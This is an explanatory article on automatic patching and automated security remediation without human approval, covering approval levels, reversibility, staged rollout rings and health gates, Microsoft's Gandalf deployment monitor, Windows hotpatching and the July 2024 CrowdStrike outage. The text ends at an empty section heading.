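# Automatic patching and automated security response without human approval: systems in use, safeguards, errors and reversibility

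## What is closed-loop remediation, and when is no human in the loop?

In closed-loop remediation, software repairs or defends computers without a person approving each action. It detects a problem, chooses a response, carries it out and checks the result. The most familiar example is a software update that installs itself. Security software also cuts infected computers off from a network, blocks internet addresses that send hostile traffic and cancels leaked passwords and keys. Large cloud companies run software that restarts or replaces broken servers.

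A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can exploit. A patch is a change to installed software. In *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Souppaya and Scarfone (2022) apply the term to changes that fix security flaws, fix ordinary faults or add features. A fleet is all the machines that one organisation manages. A security operations centre is the team that watches a fleet for signs of attack and decides how to respond.

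The main reasons for automating remediation without human approval are the volume of work and the need for speed. Souppaya and Scarfone see no way for an organisation to keep up with patching by hand, given how many machines, programs, vulnerabilities and patches it has. Attackers are also more likely to build an exploit for a vulnerability once it becomes public, so every day spent waiting for approval carries a risk. Although an untested patch is more likely to disrupt work, Souppaya and Scarfone favour speed because an organisation can largely control the disruption from its own patches but largely cannot control the disruption from a break-in.

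### One laptop, overnight

Take a Windows laptop that an accountant leaves switched on one evening, a few hours after the release of a security patch.

People at the software maker have already found the vulnerability and written the fix, so the laptop only has to detect that the fix is missing. By default, a Windows device scans for updates roughly every 22 hours, according to Microsoft's *Manage the update experience for devices*. Microsoft explains in *How Windows Update works* that the timing is random so that devices do not all contact the update server at once.

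A scheduling program called the Orchestrator then checks whether the update suits the laptop and whether the administrator's settings allow the download. A second component, the Arbiter, compares details of the laptop with a description of the update and draws up an "action list" of the files the laptop needs and what the installer should do with each. Both components make these decisions by following rules that people wrote earlier.

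The laptop then downloads the files to a temporary folder, runs the installer and, in most cases, restarts. The restart is part of the repair because the laptop may remain insecure until then. Microsoft's default is to download, install and restart automatically if an administrator has set no restart policy. A feature called active hours helps to avoid restarts during the working day.

Verification takes more than one check. Souppaya and Scarfone say the machine should confirm, before installing a patch, that it comes from its real maker and hasn't been altered. Afterwards, something should confirm that the patch is present and has taken effect, and should keep checking, because a user or an attacker may remove the patch or a restored backup may bring back the old version. These checks don't establish whether the laptop still works, since a correctly installed patch can stop the accounting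 program from opening.

If that happens, the last part of the loop is to undo the change. Souppaya and Scarfone list three ways: uninstall the patch, return to the previous version of the software, or restore the software or the whole machine from a backup. Undoing a security patch also brings back the vulnerability it fixed.

Engineers usually call a loop closed when the result of an action feeds back into the next decision. A script that installs updates at two in the morning and never checks the result is automatic but not closed-loop. Telecommunications engineers often use the term differently. A working draft from 3GPP, which writes the standards for mobile networks, describes a closed control loop as one that runs without a human operator, except perhaps for its initial configuration. In closed-loop remediation, the result must feed back into the next decision and no person approves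 the step.

### Where the person stands

The accountant was asleep and nobody approved this patch for this laptop, but somebody chose the settings that allowed it. People can be involved in an automatic action in three different ways, and the word "autonomous" tends to obscure the differences.

A person may approve each action before it takes effect, which engineers call human in the loop. A person may instead approve a standing policy of rules and thresholds, under which the machine then acts by itself any number of times. Or a person may watch what the machine has done and stop or reverse it, which is called human on the loop.

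Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, security software for company computers, offers all of these. Its settings are listed in Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*. At the strictest "semi-automation" level, every action against a suspicious file needs approval, and a request that nobody answers within seven days lapses, which has the same effect as a refusal. At the "full" level, the software acts at once on whatever it has classed as malicious and records the action in a history. The security operations team can undo the action afterwards, according to Microsoft's *Manage automated investigations*. Intermediate settings require approval only for files in the operating system's folders, or for files anywhere except temporary folders. Approval matters more for system files, because removing the wrong one can stop a computer from starting, than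 for temporary files, which few people will miss.

Full automation in this product therefore combines a standing policy with supervision after the fact. The two usually occur together, because software that acts before a person reviews the action needs a rule for when to act. How useful the supervision is depends on how attentive the analysts are. An analyst who reads the history on Monday can restore a file that the software removed on Friday, but cannot recover the work lost over the weekend.

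Most systems sold as autonomous run on standing policies of this kind. The 3GPP draft allows a human operator to supply the loop's goals or policies. ETSI's *Zero-touch network and Service Management (ZSM); Closed-Loop Automation; Part 1* (2021), a European telecommunications standard, uses the term "delegation" for an arrangement in which one part of a system assigns goals to another within stated limits and specifies when the receiver must escalate. The Windows laptop also works this way. According to Microsoft's *Windows client updates, channels, and tools*, the device checks each update against policies that the administrator set, and the user never sees the process.

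The vendor, rather than the customer's administrator, sometimes sets the rules for automatic remediation. Full automation is the default for Microsoft Defender for Endpoint customers who joined on or after 16 August 2020 and had not yet sorted their devices into groups. In January 2021, a Microsoft employee who posts as israelcohen (2021) announced in *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* the same default for customers who had opted into public previews; until then, their software had required approval before any remediation. In Defender for Business, customers cannot change the setting. People wrote the rules in each case, but many of them work for the vendor, and the customer's approval may amount to leaving the default in place.

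Labels are also a poor guide to whether a human must approve an action. Microsoft states that its "semi" level still allows automatic attack disruption, a feature that contains attacks in progress, to act without manual approval, although a customer who picks that level might expect the software to ask first.

### Levels of automation, from undersea vehicles to IBM

Attempts to grade how work is divided between a person and a computer began with a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) proposed a scale of ten levels, and *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave the scale its best-known form. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves,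 at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, at level 7 it acts and then reports, and at level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

Defender's approval queue and level 6 both have a time limit, but they differ in what happens if nobody responds before it expires. At level 6 the action goes ahead, while in Defender's queue it does not. A designer who adds a deadline to an approval step has to choose one of these defaults, which then applies on any night when nobody is at the desk.

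Parasuraman and colleagues also saw that a single number per system was too coarse. They split the work into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out, each of which can have its own level. A security tool that collects and ranks alerts by itself but leaves the response to an analyst is highly automated in the first two functions and barely automated in the others. The scale describes who does what at the moment of decision, so it doesn't account for a person who wrote a standing policy beforehand.

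In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, IBM researchers Kephart and Chess (2003) imagined computer systems that manage themselves according to goals that administrators set. Each basic unit pairs an ordinary resource, such as a database or a printer, with a manager program that monitors the resource, analyses what it observes, plans a change and executes it, drawing on a shared store of knowledge. The 3GPP draft still lists this monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop among its standard examples. The loop has no separate verification step because the next round of monitoring can check the result.

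Kephart and Chess illustrated the idea with an upgrade to an accounting system, a case similar to the laptop's. The upgrade installs five new software modules. Minutes later, automatic tests find wrong output from three of them, and the system returns to its old version without human approval. A diagnostic program then uses log files and information about the dependencies between modules to identify the single module at fault. It sends a report to a human developer, who repairs the module for a later upgrade.

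They expected trust to grow in steps, with software first collecting information for administrators, then suggesting actions, and only later making lower-level decisions itself. They also warned that self-managing systems would greatly reduce human error but would "greatly magnify the consequences of any error humans do make in specifying goals". An analyst who wrongly approves one file removal loses one file, whereas an administrator who writes the same mistake into a policy repeats it on every machine the policy covers. An attacker who alters the policy can affect all of those machines too.

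### Undoing a wrong action

How much a mistake matters depends heavily on whether someone can undo it. An action is reversible if someone can undo it exactly, as when deleting the rule that blocks an internet address lets traffic from that address flow as before. It is recoverable if someone can repair its effects, but only with effort or some loss. A patch that leaves a laptop unable to start is usually recoverable, since a technician can restore the machine from a backup, though this takes an afternoon and loses any work done since the backup. An action is irreversible if nothing can restore what was lost, as when an automatic restart wipes out half-finished transactions that a server held only in memory.

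How reversible an action is depends on the circumstances as much as on the command. Erasing a laptop is recoverable only if a full backup exists. Even a reversible action can have lasting effects. For example, unblocking an address does not recover the orders that customers could not place while it was blocked.

In *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026) measure reversibility as the estimated probability that a rollback will succeed within a time limit. They compare two repairs that might each have a 70 percent chance of working, restarting a database and clearing a cache (a store of temporary copies). The restart scores 0.25 for reversibility and the cache clearance 0.98. The restart also disturbs more of the surrounding system, scoring 0.70 against 0.10 on a scale from zero to one. A program that ranked actions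 only by their chance of success would treat the two as equal. Dai and colleagues check each risk against its own limit, alongside a measure of the program's uncertainty, so that a good score on one cannot make up for a bad score on another.

### Four quantities

Four numbers make it possible to compare systems as different as an update service and an antivirus program: how often the system acts, how often it is wrong, how far one error spreads and how long recovery takes. Engineers call the spread the blast radius, meaning the number of machines, accounts or services that one wrong action can affect. For a rough average, multiply them:

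expected loss = actions × share wrong × machines per error × hours to recover

As a hypothetical example, suppose a security tool isolates 1,000 laptops a week, 2 percent of them wrongly, and each mistake puts one laptop out of use for five hours. The expected loss is 100 laptop-hours a week. Now suppose an update service sends one patch a week to 100,000 laptops, one patch in 500 is bad, and a bad patch puts each laptop out of use for ten hours. The service's error rate is a tenth of the security tool's, but its expected loss is 2,000 laptop-hours a week. That figure is an average, and the actual loss would be a million laptop-hours about once a decade, with none in between. Releasing the patch to a few machines first, known as a staged rollout, reduces the number of machines a bad patch reaches. The formula cannot account for irreversible damage, because no number of hours repairs it.

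Vendors often publish only how much their software removes. Microsoft recommends full automation partly because customers who used it had 40 percent more "high-confidence malware samples" removed over a year than customers at lower automation levels. That figure doesn't count harmless files removed by mistake, and some of the gap may reflect approval requests that lapsed after seven days. The customers also chose or inherited their settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

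The first two quantities need to be read together, even in a careful experiment. Dai and colleagues injected faults into Train Ticket, a test application made of 41 small services, and counted a repair as false if it failed or made matters worse. A fixed list of responses, one for each type of fault, had a false-repair rate of 18.3 percent and never passed a decision to a person. Their own system had a rate of 11.2 percent but passed 36.5 percent of decisions to a person. If the lower rate counts all decisions, including the ones passed on, then about 18 percent of the repairs the software carried out itself were false, nearly the same as for the fixed list, and the improvement came from acting less often.

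## Which machines already patch themselves, and what stops a bad update from reaching them all?

Most people who own a computer or a phone already rely on software that updates itself. Browsers such as Chrome and Firefox download new versions in the background and switch to them at the next restart. Phones can install updates overnight while they charge. On Ubuntu, a Linux operating system that many servers run, the unattended-upgrades program checks for security fixes every day and installs them. WordPress, which runs a large share of the world's websites, installs its own maintenance and security releases. Owners rarely approve anything beyond the default settings.

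Companies have more reason to hesitate, since one bad patch can stop thousands of employees from working, but many now let software patch some of their machines without asking for approval. Qualys, which sells software that finds and fixes vulnerabilities, says in *Zero-Day Remediation Meets Operational Resiliency* that its systems deployed 150 million patches in a year, 40 million of them (about 27 percent) "fully autonomously". We can't tell from these figures how many machines patch themselves, because one laptop may receive dozens of patches in a year. Qualys also doesn't define "fully autonomously", so the 40 million may include thousands of patches installed under a single rule that a customer approved months earlier and never reviewed.

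### Patching without a restart

The restart is often the slowest part of patching Windows. Administrators typically give employees three to five days after an update installs before forcing a restart, according to *Securing devices faster with hotpatch updates on by default* (Tulip, Microsoft, 2026). A hotpatch changes the code of programs while they run, so the fix takes effect as soon as it installs.

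Microsoft made hotpatching the default in May 2026 for eligible company devices that receive updates through Windows Autopatch, its service for automating Windows and Office updates. More than 10 million devices were already using hotpatches by March 2026, by Microsoft's count. Administrators could opt out from 1 April, six weeks before the first affected update. The change kept their existing update delays and rollout groups, and it didn't override any hotpatching choice they had already set in a policy.

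Several administrators commenting on Tulip's announcement couldn't tell whether it applied to them. One had built all his update rules by hand and thought Autopatch was a separate product his company didn't use. Tulip replied that Autopatch now covered every Windows update policy in Microsoft's management software, and that he would have to switch the new setting to "Block" to avoid hotpatches. If he hadn't asked, his machines would have started receiving hotpatches under a policy he didn't know he had.

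Microsoft's evidence for the speed gain comes from four companies with 30,000 to 70,000 devices each, which reported getting 90 percent of their machines up to date in half the time it took before. Microsoft chose the companies, and they measured their own results. On its own fleet, Microsoft reports that 81 percent of devices enrolled in hotpatching were up to date within 24 hours of a monthly release, 90 percent within five days and 95 percent within three weeks. These figures exclude devices that aren't enrolled, including any too old to qualify.

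Hotpatching still requires some restarts, because hotpatches build on a full "baseline" update that Microsoft renews periodically and that needs a restart. Microsoft told customers in *Hotpatch-enabled devices will restart after installing the June 2026 Windows update* (2026) that June would be a baseline month and that the next hotpatch would come in August. Microsoft (2026) then announced that September's update would also need a restart, because some of its fixes changed components that can't be replaced while Windows is running. October was a planned baseline month. On that schedule, only May, August and November were restart-free in the first seven months of hotpatching by default.

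### From the first machine to the last

Hotpatching makes an update take effect sooner after a machine receives it. A bad update therefore starts doing damage sooner, so the order in which machines receive updates matters more.

Software makers control that order with rings, which are groups of machines that receive an update in stages. The smallest and earliest ring is often called the canary. After each ring receives the update, the maker waits for faults to appear, a period known as bake time. An automatic check called a health gate then looks for crashes, errors and machines that have lost contact, and the next ring gets the update only if the check passes.

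A maker with a million machines to update might test the update in a laboratory, then release it on Tuesday morning to a pilot ring of 1,000 machines. These machines install it and send back counts of crashes and errors. The gate compares the counts with the same machines' record before the update, or with similar machines that don't have it yet. It also has to check for machines that have stopped reporting, since a machine that can't start can't send an error report. If nothing looks wrong by Thursday, 10,000 more machines get the update, then 100,000 on Saturday and the remaining 889,000 on Monday. If the update fails a gate, the maker's servers stop offering it to new machines, but machines that already have it keep it until a person or program removes it.

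Real rollouts follow the same pattern with different names. Qualys sends patches that it rates as reliable through a pilot, two rings and then a broad deployment, and its software halts the sequence if a patch's rating falls to "Low Reliability". It holds patches for closer checking before they reach systems where a failure would hurt the business most. Autopatch also lets administrators pause updates or reverse them when devices miss performance targets after installation, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft flips Windows Autopatch to default hotpatch security updates*.

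A gradual rollout delays protection. In the example above, the last 889,000 machines wait six days for a security fix. Cerrudo (2026) reports in *Hackers Exploit Flaws Within 35 Minutes, CrowdStrike Finds* that, among the exploited vulnerabilities with public attack code that the security company CrowdStrike observed, 91 percent were attacked within 48 hours, and the fastest attack came after 35 minutes. The 91 percent leaves out vulnerabilities that nobody attacked, so it isn't the chance that any given flaw will be attacked within two days. But when attackers do target a flaw, a six-day rollout leaves most of the fleet unpatched when attacks are likely to begin.

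Makers therefore shorten or skip the wait when a flaw is urgent. On 13 March 2026, three days after that month's regular update, Microsoft released an emergency hotpatch that installed automatically on devices using hotpatching (Microsoft, *Windows message center*, 2026). Former security officials told DiMolfetta that pressure to fix flaws quickly can make outages more likely if the people fixing them aren't careful (*Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, 2026).

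### How large does a ring have to be?

Whether a ring catches a fault depends on how many machines are in it and how often the fault strikes. If each machine fails with probability p, and the failures are independent of each other, the chance that a ring of n machines shows at least one failure is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A small pilot will probably miss a fault that hits one machine in 10,000. Computers crash for many reasons, so a gate that reacted to a single crash would stop almost every rollout. The last column therefore gives the chance of seeing five or more failures.

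| Machines in the ring | Average number of failures | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 10% | almost nil |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.4% |
| 100,000 | 10 | over 99.99% | 97% |

Ordinary crashes make a bad update much harder to detect. Suppose one machine in 1,000 crashes on a normal day for unrelated reasons. A ring of 100,000 then has about 100 crashes a day without any update, and that number normally varies by about 10 either way. The bad update adds 10 more, which is about the same as the normal variation. A gate that triggers only at a deviation of four times the normal variation, a common way to avoid false alarms, would need about 1.6 million machines in the ring to detect this fault, which is more than the whole fleet in the example.

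The gate can detect bad updates better if it groups crashes by error message before counting them. Ten crashes with the same new error message then stand out, even among a hundred familiar ones.

A fault this rare also does less harm if the maker misses it. In a fleet of a million machines, it would break about 100, and catching it in the ring of 100,000 would save 89 of them. A fault that breaks every machine it reaches would show up in a ring of ten, and catching it there would save nearly the entire fleet. So rings work best against the failures that would otherwise do the most damage, provided that the fault is about as common in the ring as in the fleet. The danger is a fault that is rare or absent in the early rings but common in later ones.

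### Tracing a fault to the change that caused it

The example so far has one update and one gate, but a large cloud company has hundreds of updates under way at once. When servers start to crash, the gate has to identify which update is responsible. If it picks the wrong one, it stops a harmless update and lets the bad one continue.

Microsoft built a system called Gandalf to stop bad updates from spreading through Azure, its cloud service (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020, *Gandalf*). Azure had more than 300 rollouts a day, and about 45 percent of its clusters (groups of servers) received several updates on the same day. It already had laboratory tests, a policy of staged release and small monitoring programs for individual components. Gandalf supplemented these by monitoring all the rollouts together.

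Gandalf's first task was to detect problems. It stripped details such as machine names from error messages and grouped similar messages into "fault signatures". It then used the previous 30 days of data to forecast the normal hourly count for each signature, and flagged any count that differed from the forecast by more than four standard deviations.

Then it looked for the cause by comparing timing across thousands of servers. A fault on a server counted as a vote against every update that the server had received shortly before. It counted as a veto, a point in favour of innocence, for every update that the server received only afterwards, because an update can't cause a crash that came before it. Gandalf added up the votes in four time windows, namely an hour, a day, three days and the whole period since the update, and calculated a score for each pair of fault and update:

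score = sum over the four windows of w × log((P − B + 1) / (B + 1))

Here P is the number of votes in the window, B is the number of vetoes over three days, and w is a weight. A window counts only if P exceeds B. The weights fall sharply from the first window to the last, because a fault that appears minutes after an update is more likely to have been caused by it than one that appears days later.

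If 50 servers crash within an hour of receiving an update, and 2 servers had the same crash in the days before receiving it, the fraction is 49/3, about 16, which gives a high score. If 45 servers had already been crashing beforehand, the fraction is 6/46, about 0.13, and its logarithm is negative. The 50 crashes then count for almost nothing against the update, because they would probably have happened without it.

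Timing can implicate the wrong update when many servers receive two updates at about the same hour, so Gandalf also checked location. It calculated what share of the servers with the fault had received the suspected update in the relevant period, and ruled the update out if that share was too low. It attributed the fault to the remaining update with the highest score, and gradually discounted older updates so that they were less likely to be blamed for new problems.

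After the system identified a rollout as the likely cause of a fault, a separate classifier decided whether to stop the rollout, based on how many clusters, servers and customers the fault affected. The classifier was trained on past rollouts that engineers had labelled. If it decided "no-go", the deployment software stopped the rollout automatically and the responsible team received a ticket with the evidence. Engineers could adjust how much each type of fault counted. For example, they could set the weight of a restart to zero for an operating system update that always restarts servers.

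Gandalf ran a fast version of this analysis, which used data from the hour before and after each update and produced a decision in about five minutes. It also ran a slower version, which used 30 days of data and took about three hours. According to Li and colleagues, the system cut the time needed to update Azure's whole fleet by more than half, because engineers no longer had to clear every suspicious alert by email.

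Gandalf caught 155 critical failures in the software that runs on Azure's host servers over eight months in 2018. Its precision was 92.4 percent, so about one in thirteen of its stops was a false alarm. Li and colleagues also report 100 percent recall, meaning that the system caught every bad rollout, but they counted only outages in Microsoft's top severity grades, so smaller faults may have gone unnoticed.

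Gandalf assessed more than 1,200 regional rollouts for Azure's management services. It stopped 39, 2 of them wrongly, and missed 2 bad ones. Li and colleagues report recall of 99.8 percent, but Gandalf caught 37 of the 39 bad rollouts, which is 95 percent. Their figure matches the share of approved rollouts that were harmless, roughly 1,159 out of 1,161. Most rollouts are harmless, so a gate that approved everything would score about 97 percent on that measure.

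Staff also let a faulty update through after Gandalf had stopped it. The update was to the service that creates and manages virtual machines, and Gandalf stopped it because another component had begun to fail. The team responsible was sure from experience that the failures were unrelated, and the release manager asked to bypass the decision. The update moved on to the next ring, where Gandalf stopped it again for the same reason. The team then investigated properly and found that its update was at fault. By the time customers in that ring noticed problems, the team had deployed a fix.

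Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment with AIOps* later described Gandalf as one of several machine-learning tools used to run Azure. Li and colleagues had hoped to go further and predict the quality of a rollout before it began. Qualys now sells a version of that idea, a model that uses deployment data, technical discussions, vendors' notices and user reports to rate each patch as high or low in reliability. Qualys doesn't publish how often the rating is right. It offers the rating as soon as a patch comes out, when hardly anyone has installed it, and improves it as reports arrive, so customers who wait for a better rating rely on others to install the patch first.

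### Faults that pass every gate

The ring formula works only if a fault appears before the bake time ends, and many faults appear later. Li and colleagues show one that emerged more than 32 hours after the update, on a handful of servers and with no sudden jump in the count. A memory leak, in which a program slowly uses up a computer's memory, can take hours or days to cause a crash. Other faults appear only when someone uses a particular feature. In those cases p is zero during the bake time, and a larger ring doesn't help.

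The March 2026 hotpatch had such a fault. On company devices that had installed it without restarting, the "Reset this PC" function could fail and return the user to the desktop with an error message, according to Microsoft's *March 10, 2026—Hotpatch KB5079420 (OS Builds 26200.7979 and 26100.7979)* (2026). People seldom reset a computer in the week after an update, so the fault would have shown up on few machines in an early ring.

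Faults that take time to appear can also be traced to the wrong update. In Azure, a faulty update to one component deleted a folder that nothing needed at the time. Later, a customer's operating system update tried to use the folder and failed. Gandalf wrongly attributed the failure to the operating system update.

The formula also assumes that the machines in the ring resemble the rest of the fleet. If one machine in 1,000 has an unusual network card that the update breaks, a random ring of 1,000 has a 63 percent chance of including at least one. But companies rarely choose pilot rings at random and tend to pick their own IT staff. If those staff all have the same new laptop, without the unusual card, the chance is zero. Li and colleagues found that incompatibility was among the most common problems that Gandalf caught, often because engineers had tested an update on the newest hardware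 and software while many servers in use were older.

Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft services failed around noon on Thursday, 12 November 2026, and within about an hour users in 74 countries and territories had reported problems, according to Spiker (2026), in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage*. At the worst point, more than 80 percent of the servers in an important network gateway had stopped responding. The outage combined an unusual configuration with a fault that appeared late. Microsoft traced the fault to a software change that it began releasing in July and that had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble, so even Gandalf's 30-day window would have closed long before the failure.

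According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the defect existed only in a non-standard configuration of Windows that its email service used, and it appeared only under heavy load. On 12 November, maintenance had taken some servers out of service, Teams traffic had moved onto the email gateways, and North American demand was at its daily peak, a combination Microsoft considers normal. When servers began to fail, the system automatically moved their traffic elsewhere.

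Microsoft's laboratories had tested the change with a different mix of traffic and equipment. The test machines were less powerful than the real ones, and the defect was worse on newer servers with more processor cores. Azure's engineers had the opposite problem in 2018, when they tested on the latest equipment and the older servers failed, so no choice of test machine protects against both. A company can include some of every common configuration in its early rings, but a small ring can't easily reproduce the load of serving the whole world.

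Rings can also fail because of faults in the software that manages them. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* gives Microsoft's explanation of an earlier Office outage. Microsoft normally released changes through five rings over several days, starting with a ring that held no customer data, then moving to its own employees and finally to customers. A hidden defect stopped the deployment system from reading its instructions correctly, so it sent the change to all five rings at once.

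Azure Front Door, which directs internet traffic to customers' websites, had a similar failure. A software defect let a faulty configuration through, causing an outage of about eight hours, according to CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage*. Microsoft blocked further changes and, at 17:40 UTC, began restoring the last configuration known to work. It did this in phases too, to keep the recovering system stable, and declared the outage over shortly after midnight.

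### The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024

The best-known failure of an automatic update had a different cause. On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, its security software, which companies install to detect and stop attacks on their computers. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update crashed about 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but they belonged largely to organisations that run important services. CrowdStrike had no rings for this kind of update, though even a very small ring would probably have caught the fault.

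Falcon's program on each computer, called the sensor, runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system. It loads early when the computer starts so that it is in place before an attacker's software can run. CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. The first was to release new versions of its code, which CrowdStrike tested automatically and manually, then gave to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The second kind of update, called Rapid Response Content, described new patterns of suspicious behaviour for the existing code to look for. CrowdStrike regarded this as configuration data and sent it to all customers at once, including those who had kept their sensors on older versions.

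The fault began in February 2024, when CrowdStrike released sensor version 7.11 with a new way to detect attacks that abuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. A definitions file allowed each detection rule of this type to examine 21 pieces of information, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 (CrowdStrike, *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, 2024).

For almost five months this made no difference. Every rule CrowdStrike wrote in that period had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st position, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. All 12 of CrowdStrike's automated test cases had a wildcard there too. A stress test on 5 March passed. The company released its first rule that day and three more in April, and all four worked.

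On 19 July CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st position. Before release, a program called the Content Validator checked the rules against the definitions file. It passed that rule because the rule used 21 fields and the file allowed 21, but the file described the sensor incorrectly.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons for releasing the rules without further tests: the stress test in March, trust in the validator, and the success of the earlier rules. None of this evidence involved a rule that used the 21st field. Nobody had run the new rule on an actual sensor, though doing so on a single test computer would have revealed the fault by crashing it.

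The update went out at 04:09 UTC. The next time Windows reported activity of the relevant kind, the sensor tried to read a 21st value from a list of 20, which meant reading memory past the end of the list. The sensor had no check to catch this. Such an error in an ordinary program usually closes only that program, but the sensor was running in the kernel, where the same error crashes the whole computer.

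CrowdStrike withdrew the update at 05:27 UTC, 78 minutes after releasing it. Only Windows machines that ran version 7.11 or later and were online in that period could receive it. The withdrawal was fast for a company responding to a worldwide failure, but far too slow to contain an update that went to every connected machine without a pause.

Withdrawing the bad file kept it from reaching more machines but did little for those that already had it, because the sensor read it from disk each time the computer started. A machine that crashed during startup might never stay connected long enough to download the corrected file. CrowdStrike advised customers to restart so that the machine had another chance to finish the download before crashing, preferably over a network cable, which connects sooner than wifi. If that didn't work, someone had to start the computer in a special mode and remove the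 file by hand, according to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024). Computers with encrypted disks could also require a recovery key, a long code unique to each machine. For cloud servers, administrators could detach the disk, attach it to a working server, delete the file and put the disk back.

The update was reversible on CrowdStrike's servers but only recoverable on its customers' computers. CrowdStrike introduced automated repair techniques on 22 July, three days after the failure. It reported that the number of Windows sensors online had returned to more than 97 percent of its level before the update by the evening of 24 July, and to about 99 percent by 29 July. The number normally varies by about 1 percent from week to week, so 99 percent is close to full recovery.

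The 97 percent figure counts all Windows sensors, including those on machines that never crashed, so it overstates the share of crashed machines that had recovered. CrowdStrike didn't publish what share of machines had crashed. If half had, 97 percent online would mean that 6 percent of the crashed machines, around 500,000 computers, were still down after five days.

### What CrowdStrike changed, and how the changes have performed

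CrowdStrike corrected the number of fields and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of a list. It also began to test every new rule, and to test each field with something other than a wildcard. These changes prevent a repeat of that crash. The change in how it releases content matters more for the next fault, because that fault will presumably be different.

CrowdStrike vice president Adam Meyers told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives that Rapid Response Content now goes out through "increasing rings of deployment", SecurityWeek reported. The company collects data from each ring during a waiting period, called the bake time, and can withdraw the content before it goes further. Meyers also said that CrowdStrike released such content 10 to 12 times a day and now treated it as code, according to CRN's *CrowdStrike Exec*. At that rate, a bake time of several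 days would leave dozens of updates waiting in the rings at any moment, and customers in the last ring would lack protection against the newest attacks. CrowdStrike hasn't said how long the bake time is.

By July 2025 customers could also set different update schedules for test systems, ordinary workstations and critical servers, as CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) describes. They could "pin" machines to a particular version of the content and see when each one last received an update. A hospital, for example, can now send new content to its office computers a day before its ward systems. A pinned machine, however, doesn't receive the content it needs to recognise new attacks until someone unpins it.

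Two other changes deal with the machines that withdrawing the update couldn't fix. CrowdStrike's sensor can now detect that a computer is crashing repeatedly and switch it into a safe mode. Microsoft has added a Windows 11 feature called quick machine recovery, which finds and repairs some startup failures without a technician at the keyboard.

It is hard to tell how well the new rings work. CrowdStrike's anniversary account lists what the company built but gives no results, such as how many releases a ring has stopped, how many machines those releases reached, or what share of customers delay or pin their content. CrowdStrike hasn't had another publicly known failure on the scale of July 2024, and one that large would be difficult to hide.

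That is weaker evidence than it seems. CrowdStrike sends out 10 to 12 releases a day, or around 4,000 a year, and nearly all releases under the old process caused no widespread crash either. Suppose the old process caused one disaster every five years on average. CrowdStrike would then have had about a 62 percent chance of avoiding another between July 2024 and December 2026, even if it had changed nothing. A count of the bad releases that stopped in an early ring would be much stronger evidence, and CrowdStrike could publish one.

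## How often do automatic patches break things, and can they be undone?

Failure rates for patches range from below 0.1 percent of installations to more than half of monthly Windows releases, mostly because people count different things. Both figures can be true, since a faulty release may reach a hundred million machines and cause trouble on only a few thousand.

### Patches that needed a second patch

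In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) examined 136 entries from 1999 to 2001 in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. They found no patch for 24 of them. Software makers later revised or withdrew the patches for 20 of the other 112 entries, about 18 percent. Three of the 19 replacement patches were also faulty.

These figures count revisions and don't show how many machines broke or how badly. Beattie and colleagues counted one Microsoft patch as bad from the day of its release, although it worked for four months until a larger Windows update conflicted with it. Their co-author Shostack put the rate of bad patches at about one in six in a mailing-list post, *Microsoft and Security*. He remarked that administrators remember bad patches and forget the ones that work, so their impressions probably overstate the problem.

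Half of the faulty patches went more than 17.5 days before anyone announced a problem, and one went 500 days. New reports of faults slowed after about 10 days and again after about 30, so Beattie and colleagues suggested waiting for one of those two points. They admitted that the advice would work much less well if everyone followed it. It has also aged badly, because attackers now often exploit a flaw within two days of its disclosure. The rule behind it still holds, though. Leaving out the labour of installation, an administrator should patch as soon as:

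chance the patch is bad × cost of recovering from it ≤ chance of a break-in × cost of the break-in

Suppose recovering from a bad patch takes 10 hours of work and recovering from a break-in takes 1,000. With an 18 percent chance that the patch is bad, installing it makes sense once the chance of a break-in without it reaches 0.18 percent. If the bad patch destroys data and recovery also takes 1,000 hours, the threshold rises to 18 percent. Installing patches untested is therefore reasonable mainly when they are easy to undo.

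A patch can also fail by leaving part of the vulnerability open. Researchers who searched the change histories of open-source projects in 2017 estimated that about 7 percent of security fixes were incomplete in this way and about 5 percent introduced new errors. They examined only 50 fixes by hand, and their estimates are probably too low because they could find a follow-up change only if its author had mentioned the original fix. Developers typically took six months to finish an incomplete fix and about a month to correct one that introduced errors.

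Incomplete fixes occur in the Linux kernel even though its developers follow stricter procedures for security fixes than for other repairs. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes in the Linux Kernel* (2025) traces the causes of 26 of them. A machine with an incomplete fix can pass automatic checks that the patch is present, that it has taken effect and that nothing has crashed.

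### Emergency corrections to Windows

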